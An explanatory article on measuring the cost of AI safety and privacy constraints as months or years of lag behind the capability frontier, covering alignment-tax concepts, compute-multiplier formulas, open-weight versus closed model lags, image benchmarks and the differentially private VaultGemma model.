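# Measuring the cost of AI safety constraints in years of lost capability progress

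## What it means to state a safety cost in years

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that any one training example can change the finished model's behaviour only slightly. The guarantee made the model less capable. To give an idea of how much, Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, compared the model with an older one of similar size and concluded that today's private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier.

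Researchers more often give the cost of a safety or privacy method in points lost on a test than in years. Points mean little to anyone outside the field, and a loss of four on one test may matter more than a loss of ten on another. Years are easier to understand and put very different methods on one scale, so a developer can compare how far back a privacy guarantee and a filter for dangerous requests would each set its product. The drawback is that the number of years also depends on how fast the rest of the field is improving. The same loss of ability puts a model more years behind when the field moves slowly than when it moves fast.

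A *constrained model* is one that its developer trains or deploys under a safety or privacy requirement that may lower its performance. The *frontier* at a given date is the best score that any unconstrained model has reached by then. The *capability lag* of a constrained model is the time from when the frontier first reached that model's score to the model's release.

### The safety tax and its price

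A lag is one way to measure a *safety tax*, which is any cost of making a model safer. Many sources call this an "alignment tax", where alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. The earliest use Wiktionary cites is from a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, defines the tax as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative, including money, developer time, additional computation and lost performance.

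Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, sorted safety costs into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a drop in some capability compared with the unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the safety work, including researchers' time, computation, and pay for the people who give feedback. Leike roughly estimated this tax for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, at 5 to 20 percent of the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between finishing a pretrained model and having a version aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of the post Leike thought three months would be enough because the team could reuse its data and code. He did not expect the saving to last, since more capable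 models will eventually need new techniques.

Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to recover it. If an aligned model needs T percent more computation at inference, when it answers questions, to match the baseline's score on some capability, the tax is T percent. The model can use the extra computation for best-of-n sampling, in which it writes n answers and a ranking procedure keeps the best. A model that always needs two attempts has a 100 percent tax. For a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. By his own definition this should be 30 percent, because the baseline also has to produce one answer, so the average task takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the baseline's computation.

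A percentage of this kind converts directly into money, and it converts into time once we know how fast the price of a fixed level of performance is falling. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates that the price developers charge falls between fivefold and thirteenfold a year. A 100 percent tax doubles the price of an answer, and at those rates falling prices make up for the doubling in three to five months. But this is a lag in price, and it applies only where extra attempts can recover what the constraint took away. More samples can't recover a fact that private training kept out of the model, for example.

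### Lag and delay

A capability lag is easily confused with a release delay, because either can leave a model the same number of months behind the frontier. If a company finishes a model level with the frontier and holds it back for three months of safety testing, the model's scores don't change, but it comes out three months behind if competitors keep releasing better models in the meantime. If the company instead releases the model at once, under a constraint that lowers its scores to those of the best model three months earlier, it is also three months behind. Faster or earlier testing removes the delay but doesn't raise the lowered scores, which requires a better method or more computation. When a model is both delayed and constrained, the months add up.

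Kokotajlo (2020) had already made a similar distinction in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, between competitiveness in performance, in cost and in date. A LessWrong comment on it suggests there may be a mild tradeoff between cost and date. Some safety schemes are well worked out but need enormous amounts of computation, while others need little computation but a lot of tinkering and cautious testing.

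Early claims about safety and time were about delay. In 2017 Yudkowsky proposed, in a text now on the Alignment Forum, that a careful project would need at least 50 percent more time than a project cutting every corner, or two years more, whichever is less. That is at least eighteen months more if the rival needs three years, and at least two years more if the rival needs four years or longer. Both projects are assumed to have the same ideas and similar computing resources, so the proposal is about how long the work takes, and a capability lag could add to that delay.

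### Two ways to calculate a lag

The direct method uses scores. If a constrained model comes out on date t, and the frontier first reached the same score on date t*, the lag is

L = t − t*

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 was the first model to reach 150, on 7 August 2025. A constrained model released on 1 January 2026 with a score of 150 would have a lag of 147 days, a little under five months. Dividing the gap in scores by the frontier's yearly gain gives another estimate. The frontier stood at about 155 by that January and had been rising by 14 points a year, so the five-point gap amounts to a little over four months. The two estimates differ because the frontier rises in steps, one release at a time.

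The choice of score can matter more than the arithmetic. Developers often track pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after 3.5 Sonnet. A constrained model released alongside 3.7 Sonnet that matched 3.5 Sonnet in every respect would therefore trail by eight months on the index but not on loss.

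Sometimes there is no suitable score, and researchers know only that a safe training method needs k times as much computation as ordinary training to get the same result. This *compute multiplier* also converts into time. Let G be the factor by which the frontier's *effective compute* grows in a year, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that a method twice as efficient counts as twice the computation. A constrained model with effective compute E performs like an unconstrained model with E/k. The frontier was at E/k some L years ago, where L satisfies G^L = k. Taking logarithms,

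L = ln k / ln G

With G = 6, a constraint that needs 25 percent more computation (k = 1.25) causes a lag of 0.223 / 1.792 = 0.125 years, or about a month and a half. A constraint that needs ten times as much causes a lag of 2.303 / 1.792 = 1.29 years, or about fifteen months. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of k, squaring k only doubles the lag, so k = 100 gives about two and a half years. A lag of a few years can therefore represent a very large multiplier. Five years corresponds to k = 6^5, or nearly 7,800.

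### Which growth to count

The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then related a model's capability C to its training computation F:

C = a ln F + b

Here *a* is the return to more computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *a* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has models of several sizes that share one training recipe, so differences within a generation reflect computation alone. The average estimate of *a* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 per year. Achieving that gain through computation alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much computation, so better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year.

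This rate leaves out better chips and bigger budgets. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and spending on hardware by a factor of 2.5. Including better hardware raises G from 6 to 9, so a tenfold compute multiplier means losing under thirteen months of progress instead of fifteen. Including spending as well raises G to 22.5 and reduces the loss to about nine months. Genewein and colleagues use a lower rate for algorithms, threefold a year, which gives a combined rate of 11.25 that they round down to 10.

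| Sources of growth | G | Lag at k = 1.25 | Lag at k = 2 | Lag at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, lower estimate | 3 | 2.4 months | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| Algorithms, Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.5 months | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Same, plus better hardware | 9 | 1.2 months | 3.8 months | 13 months |
| All sources, Genewein and colleagues | 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 12 months |
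| All sources, with algorithms at 6 | 22.5 | 0.9 months | 2.7 months | 9 months |

Which row to use depends on the comparison. Better algorithms, better chips and more money all move the frontier, so the full growth rate is the right one for measuring a lag behind it. The algorithmic rate alone shows how long ago a developer with the same computing budget could have trained an unconstrained model as good as the constrained one. That number may be more useful for a university group whose budget hardly changes.

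Data from Ho and colleagues allow a rough check on the full rate. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 would have come with computation held fixed. Putting 0.55 into the exponent gives effective compute growing about 26-fold a year. Dividing out the sixfold gain from algorithms leaves a factor of about 4.5 for computation itself. This fits well with direct estimates of growth in the largest training runs, which are about fourfold a year in Genewein and colleagues and fivefold in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

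The algorithmic part is much less certain. Ho and colleagues' estimates across the three Llama generations range from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold one. Their central estimate is 9 times a year when they follow the most efficient models of each date instead of the most capable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least computation and arrives at 16 to 60 times a year, against about 3 in an older study of data up to 2023. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of G, the twentyfold difference between G = 3 and G = 60 changes the lag for a tenfold multiplier less than fourfold, from 25 months to just under seven. At the bottom of the range, where G is 1, the formula is undefined, because if algorithms never improve,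 the same budget would not have bought a worse unconstrained model at any earlier date.

Efficiency also depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. They extrapolate that it would be about 77 times as efficient for training runs of the size common in 2017. A single efficiency figure therefore applies only at a particular scale. In these terms, a safety constraint is a change of algorithm that makes training less efficient, and a multiplier of 1.25 in a small experiment may not be 1.25 at the frontier.

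This complicates G as well. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company uses 10^25 operations for its 2025 model and three times as many for its 2026 model. It would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model with its 2025 algorithms, so the new algorithms appear to save a factor of a little over three. At the 2025 budget, however, the new algorithms match only what the old ones would do with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a saving of a factor of 2.5. The savings differ because the new algorithms work better in large runs. The larger saving is the right one for measuring a lag behind the actual frontier, because the frontier did get the extra computation. A developer whose budget had not grown would have seen only the smaller saving.

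### How a lag moves over time

A lag is a snapshot, and later models can widen or close it. Suppose the frontier gains g points a year and successive constrained models gain c. Over a year the constrained models climb c points, a distance that took the frontier c/g years. The date they match therefore moves forward by c/g years while the calendar moves forward by one, and the lag changes by

1 − c/g years per year

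According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without the long step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI's o1 models introduced. If a safety rule had forbidden such reasoning, and models under it had kept to the slower pace, they would have fallen another 1 − 6/14 = 0.57 years, or about seven months, behind the frontier each year.

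If safe training always needs k times as much compute, constrained models stay a constant distance below the frontier on any scale that rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. They improve as fast as frontier models (c = g), so their lag stays at ln k / ln G years as long as G, the factor by which effective compute grows each year, does not change. The extra cost in dollars can still grow every year, because the same multiplier adds more to the cost of a larger training run.

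G may well be changing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Anthropic has a formal threshold for capability progress, set at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers a less dramatic explanation. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so each company may have had one jump, caused by the same move to large-scale training for reasoning. If that is right, there is less reason to expect G to keep rising.

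Either way, a faster frontier shortens the lag even when the constraint reduces capability by as much as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) converts a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's index into three weeks of progress, at a pace of 29 points a year. At half that pace, the same gap would equal six weeks. In the compute formula, doubling the pace means squaring G, from 6 to 36, which cuts the lag for a tenfold multiplier from 15.4 months to 7.7. The lag falls gradually because the g in the expression above is the frontier's speed at the earlier date when it was at the constrained model's level, and for a while that date still lies in the slow period. New constrained models already improve at the doubled pace, so c/g is 2 and the lag falls by a month each month until it settles at 7.7 months.

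If the tax falls as models grow, constrained models improve faster than the frontier. With G at 6, a drop in the multiplier k from 10 to 5 over a year cuts the lag from about fifteen months to eleven. The lag is zero when k is 1 and negative when k is below 1. A negative lag corresponds to what Leike calls a negative performance tax, since alignment training has sometimes raised a model's scores on several benchmarks.

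In the worst case, a constrained method stops improving, perhaps because nobody tries it on larger models or adapts it to newer designs. Then c is zero and the lag grows by a full year every year, regardless of how fast the frontier moves. A long lag may therefore reflect neglect more than a large multiplier. At G = 6, a five-year lag could mean a multiplier in the thousands, or it could mean that the method was level with the frontier five years ago and nobody has worked on it since. Telling these cases apart requires at least two constrained models from different dates, and preferably a direct measurement of k.

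## How a lag is measured: open-weight models behind closed ones

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. A *closed* model is available only as a service. Researchers have repeatedly measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using several methods and often the same models, so this lag is a good test of how much a lag's length depends on how it is measured. Openness is not a safety constraint, though, and open-weight models trail closed ones for many reasons, including smaller budgets.

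### Timing one score at a time

The simplest method takes one benchmark and sets thresholds at a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on various benchmarks when it came out on 12 September 2024. R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the lag at each is 130 days, or 4.3 months. If the same two models determine the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the method counts only one of those lags. It excludes a threshold if an important model that was never tested on the benchmark would probably have reached it first.

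The 4.3-month lag could be assigned to either date. The backward-looking version uses January 2025, when R1 came out, and measures the age of the closed models that the best open ones now match. The forward-looking version uses September 2024 and measures how long open models took to match the best closed model of that date. A developer who wants to know when a constrained model will match today's frontier needs the forward-looking number, which nobody can know yet. Leaving out thresholds that open models haven't reached yet would make recent forward-looking lags look too short, because a threshold that a closed model first passed three months ago has a measured lag only if an open model caught up within those three months. The backward-looking version avoids this problem and fits the earlier definition of a capability lag.

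The average over thresholds can still be longer than the lag at a model's best score. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, reached one threshold on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, about ten months after closed models had. The model as a whole was less than ten months behind. It had passed several thresholds at once, including lower ones that closed models had passed long before.

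Luck also affects the dates. Scores vary a little from run to run, so the first model to pass a threshold has often scored slightly above its true ability. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass early by luck. If each model just below a threshold has a 30 percent chance of passing by luck, at least one of five will pass 83 percent of the time. The date for closed models is then too early, which makes the measured lag too long. This bias is likely to be worse for safety constraints, where a single constrained model may be compared with the best of several dozen unconstrained ones.

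### Public and private tests

The threshold method was applied in 2026 to 17 benchmarks, with about 110 usable crossings. It gave a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot access. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so the growth is probably real, though the size of the lag is uncertain.

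The most likely reason for the difference is *contamination*, meaning that a model's training data includes test questions or material very close to them. Developers can also tune a model to a public test without training on its questions. If either is more common among open-weight models, they will look closer to the frontier on public tests than they are.

Some of the difference may come from the private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to some material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and closed models may have been exposed to ARC-AGI questions when testers sent them through the developers' servers. Both would make closed models look better and lengthen the measured lag. The public tests have weaknesses too, since developers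 themselves reported about 70 percent of the scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

The private figure is therefore probably somewhat too high and the public one too low. The same problem arises in measuring the lag from a safety constraint whenever the constrained model and its unconstrained rivals have had different exposure to the test. A model trained with differential privacy may also gain less from leaked questions than an ordinary model, and some of its apparent lag would then be due to the ordinary model's unfair advantage.

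### Timing a combined index

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability and soon becomes too easy. Epoch AI's combined index, the ECI, gets round both problems. In the method of Ho and colleagues, on which the index builds, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

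A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the answers right. Fitting all the results together makes two models comparable even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks a model can complete, as measured by METR.

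The formula also shows why easy tests are uninformative. Raising s(C − D) from 0 to 1 lifts the expected score from 50 to 73 percent, but raising it from 3 to 4 lifts the score only from 95 to 98 percent. A perfect score would imply infinite capability, so whoever fits the model has to treat 100 percent as some slightly lower number. Treating it as 99 percent gives 4.6 for s(C − D), and treating it as 99.9 percent gives 6.9. In November 2026, soon after the index moved to a new statistical method, Tim H reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

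SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, uses a different set of benchmarks for each period and sets the period's best result to 100. This keeps the tests from becoming too easy, but scores from different periods can't be compared, so the method can't measure a lag of several years.

Epoch AI has calculated the open-weight lag on its index twice. For January 2023 to October 2025, it plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores over time and averaged how far the open-weight line trailed the closed one. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up when the difference between the scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2 (125) caught up with GPT-4 (126) after about 14 months.

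For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and refitted the index. It counted the open model as level if that model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points.

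### Why eight points came to four months

At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take nearly seven months, but comparing dates gave a lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from the rule about ties. Epoch AI reports that the average would have been six months if the open model had needed a strictly higher score than the closed one. The rule is sensible because small differences in the index may be noise, but it always favours the model that is behind. It also shortens the lag more when the scores are less certain. A constrained model with results on only a few benchmarks would have a very uncertain score, so it could tie with much more recent models and appear to have a short lag.

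The remaining month comes from uneven progress. On the scores Epoch AI published in September, the frontier rose from 150 points with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that pace, 16.5 points a year, 8 points take just under six months. Dividing the gap by a long-run average rate gives the wrong lag whenever the frontier has recently moved faster or slower than usual. In September 2026 this method underestimated the lag instead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at 5 points, which converts to a little over four months. But the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3, a level closed models had passed on 5 March, 180 days earlier. The gap in points had shrunk because the closed frontier had barely moved since April, but those months still counted towards the lag.

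The scores also change as Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. In its May data, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time. In the September data, the gap between them was 10.7 points.

With the September scores and no allowance for ties, the average lag for January to May is nearly seven months. Most days in that period fall between releases, when the lag grows as the best open model ages. Kimi K2.5 was 173 days behind when it came out in January and 242 days behind by early April, just before a better open model replaced it. Counting only the release days of the three open models that led during this period gives an average of about five months. The same five months can therefore yield a lag of four months, five months or nearly seven, and a capability lag measured at release will usually be shorter than an average over all days.

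Individual lags can also be irregular in ways that are lost in an average. The frontier rises in steps, so a small difference in score can move the matching date by months. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. An open model scoring 126.2 would be matched to March 2023 and one scoring 126.3 to February 2024, even though the uncertainty on either closed model's score is several points wide.

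R1 shows the same effect. It scored 139.7 on the index, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) and the full o1 (142.7). The first closed model to equal or beat it was therefore o1, released 34 days earlier, so by this method R1's lag was 34 days. By the thresholds described earlier, it was 130 days.

### The lag in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measurement, using the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. It counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model equalled or beat an open-weight model's score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had replaced it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175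 days behind on its release on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later.

Raschka's figures for earlier models are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 days for R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3. His figure for R1 is the same as the threshold method's, because both match R1 to models from 12 September 2024. His figure for Llama agrees less well with the ECI. On the ECI, the first closed model to reach Llama's score is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days before Llama, and Epoch AI's rule for ties treats the two as level, which makes the lag zero.

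A lag also doesn't measure how many points ahead the leader is. In the numbers from Artificial Analysis, the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Ergo 323. Kimi was 31 points behind the leader and lagged by 93 days. Ergo was only 14 points behind Kimi, but its lag was 84 days longer. Kimi's lag would be the same if Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 400, because it depends only on when a closed model first reached 337. A sudden jump in the leading score lengthens the lag only later, as constrained or open models take time to catch up.

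Extrapolating such a lag is risky. In June 2026 Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and calculated that the open-weight lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He also found that the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On the predicted day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Extrapolating from Mozilla's task-length data could lead to the same mistake. In that data, open models are about 4.4 months behind, and their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year, but the lag measured by the threshold method was growing.

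The lag also depends on the kind of ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag for hacking. Which model is at the frontier can also depend on the ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software.

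For general capability in 2026, nearly all of these results fall between three and ten months. If a safety constraint appears to cause a delay of a month or two, that delay is therefore hard to distinguish from the effects of the method, unless the constrained and unconstrained models were given the same tests under the same conditions. A lag of several years is much too long to be explained by the choice of method.

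### A dated frontier for image recognition

Much of the research on privacy and on resistance to attack uses image classifiers, for which no such index exists. Two benchmarks have long enough histories to stand in for one. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 10,000 reserved for testing. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers normally report results on a further 50,000. The table gives the percentage of images that each system classified correctly on its first guess.

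| Year | CIFAR-10 | System | ImageNet | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 78.9 | Convolutional deep belief network | 52.9 | Sparse coding |
| 2011 | 82.0 | Learned receptive fields | 54.3 | Fisher vectors |
| 2012 | 90.5 | Network tuned by Bayesian optimisation | 59.3 | AlexNet |
| 2013 | 91.2 | Network in Network | 64.3 | OverFeat |
| 2014 | 96.5 | Fractional max-pooling | 75.6 | VGG |
| 2015 | 96.5 | No clear gain | 81.2 | Inception-v3 |
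| 2016 | 96.5 | DenseNet | 82.3 | Inception-v4 |
| 2017 | 97.6 | NASNet | 82.7 | NASNet |
| 2018 | 99.0 | GPipe | 85.4 | ResNeXt with Instagram photos |
| 2019 | 99.4 | Big Transfer (BiT) | 87.5 | Big Transfer (BiT) |
| 2020 | 99.5 | Vision Transformer | 88.6 | Vision Transformer |
| 2021 | 99.5 | No clear gain | 90.9 | CoAtNet |
| 2022 | 99.5 | No clear gain | 91.0 | CoCa |

The figures come from the papers that introduced each system, except for the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet results, which the AlexNet paper reports for a slightly different test set. Each system was the best of its year or close to it. From 2012 on, the ImageNet column includes only single networks, because averaging several networks' answers adds a few points and constrained models are rarely averaged this way.

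By this table, a constrained classifier from 2020 that reached 88 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be about eight years behind, because the frontier passed that level in 2012. One that reached 80 percent on ImageNet would be about five years behind.

The comparison should also account for training data. From 2018 onwards, the leading ImageNet systems were trained on very large collections of outside images, and the leading CIFAR-10 systems were trained on larger image sets first. In 2018, the best network trained on ImageNet alone scored about a point lower than the figure in the table. If a constrained model had no outside data, part of its gap to the later rows is due to the missing data rather than the constraint.

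Contamination affects these benchmarks too. Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler found in 2019 that 3.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images have near-duplicates in the training set. In the same year, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones. A lag depends more on the order in which models reached a level than on the level itself, so the drop in accuracy is less of a concern as long as both models were tested on the same version of the benchmark.

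### Where the image benchmarks stop working

Lags on CIFAR-10 first became hard to measure at the end of 2014, when the best accuracy reached 96.5 percent, where it stayed until 2017. A classifier released in late 2018 therefore has a lag of four years if it scores 96.5 percent, but less than two years if it scores 96.6. That difference of a tenth of a point is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.18 points at this accuracy with 10,000 test images.

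Progress resumed in 2017, but by 2018 the best systems scored 99 percent and the benchmark was *saturated*, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. The half-point gain between 2018 and 2020 amounts to 50 images. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about half a percent of the test images are mislabelled, so a classifier at 99.5 percent may have no real errors left. ImageNet scores levelled off at about 91 percent in 2021. The same team estimated that about 6 percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, and many of its photographs show several objects, only one of which counts as correct.

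Suppose a developer releases a constrained classifier in December 2026 that scores 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10. The frontier first reached that score in 2020, so the formula gives a lag of six years. But the best unconstrained classifier released that day would also score about 99.5 percent and get the same six-year lag. Comparing the two scores directly would suggest no lag, which is equally unfounded because the test can't measure any advantage the unconstrained model has.

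Scores well below a benchmark's ceiling can still be matched to a meaningful date. An ImageNet score of 75 percent matches the 2014 frontier whether the constrained model came out in 2018 or 2026. A simple check for scores near the ceiling is to run the same calculation on an unconstrained model from the same date as the constrained one. If that model also appears to be years behind, the benchmark is saturated at that level and the lag does not measure the effect of the constraint.

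## The five-year lag of Google's private language model

Google estimates that VaultGemma performs like a non-private model from roughly five years earlier. It bases this estimate on a comparison with one older model, OpenAI's GPT-2. VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters, and the largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Google published enough about VaultGemma's training for outsiders to check the estimate and calculate how much computation the privacy guarantee required.

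### What differential privacy guarantees

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, and these can include names, addresses and phone numbers. To guard against such leaks, Google used differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for any computation on a set of records. Here the computation is training, and its result is the finished model.

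Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible finished models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The *privacy budget* ε limits how much adding or removing one training record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit. For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10^−10. Since e^2 is about 7.4, adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from an allowance of about one in nine billion. Someone who starts out thinking there is an even chance that a certain record was in the training data can therefore become at most about 88 percent sure (7.4 / 8.4), however closely they study the model. A real attacker would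 usually learn much less.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model never trained on that sequence. A text that occurs in several sequences gets weaker protection, because each copy counts as a separate record. The standard bound multiplies ε by the number of copies, so five copies raise ε from 2 to 10 and the factor from 7.4 to about 22,000. Someone whose address appears on many web pages therefore gets little protection from the guarantee. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together where it is clear which data belongs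 to whom.

### Clipping and noise

At each step of ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is the direction to move the parameters to reduce the model's error on that example fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little in the resulting direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and leave a recognisable trace in the model.

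Martín Abadi and colleagues published the usual private version, *DP-SGD* (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), in 2016. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate each example's gradient separately, and if it is longer than a fixed limit C, shorten it to C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise, and divide by the batch size B.
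4. Move the parameters in the resulting direction.
5. Add the privacy loss from this step to a running total.

In symbols, where gᵢ is the gradient of example i and N is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate, the private gradient is

(1/B) · (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N)

Clipping limits each example's contribution to C, and the noise is large enough to hide a contribution of that size. The random choice of batches also helps, because an observer can't tell which steps used a given example. Developers normally choose ε and the number of steps first, then calculate the σ they need.

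The noise does not grow with the batch, so dividing by a larger batch size B shrinks it. VaultGemma's σ was 0.614 and its average batch had 517,989 sequences. Across a billion parameters, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about 0.614 × √(10^9) / 517,989, or 0.037 times C. With the same noise and a batch of 1,000, it would be about 19 times C. The averaged gradient can't be longer than C, so the noise would overwhelm it. This is why private training needs so much computation and why, according to Google's scaling laws, it works best with much larger batches and smaller models than ordinary training.

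### How Google trained VaultGemma

VaultGemma has much the same design as Google's Gemma 2 models and was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as the largest Gemma 2 model. According to the VaultGemma Team's technical report (2025), training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. Random sampling produces batches of varying size, which slow the chips down, so Google padded small batches and cut large ones to a fixed size.

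Google also shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens, which freed computation for larger batches. As a result, VaultGemma accepts only 1,024 tokens of input, the same as GPT-2, while the non-private Gemma 3 1B accepts 32,000. None of Google's reported benchmarks needs a long input, so the scores do not reflect this loss.

Developers can save compute by pretraining a model normally and using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a particular use. But this protects only the fine-tuning data. The model may have memorised personal details during pretraining, and anyone who downloads its weights can try to extract them.

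### Benchmark results

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the seven benchmarks in Google's comparison, along with the score a model could get without understanding the questions.

| Benchmark | Task | Without understanding | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical problems | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
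| ARC-Easy | School science | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | no score |
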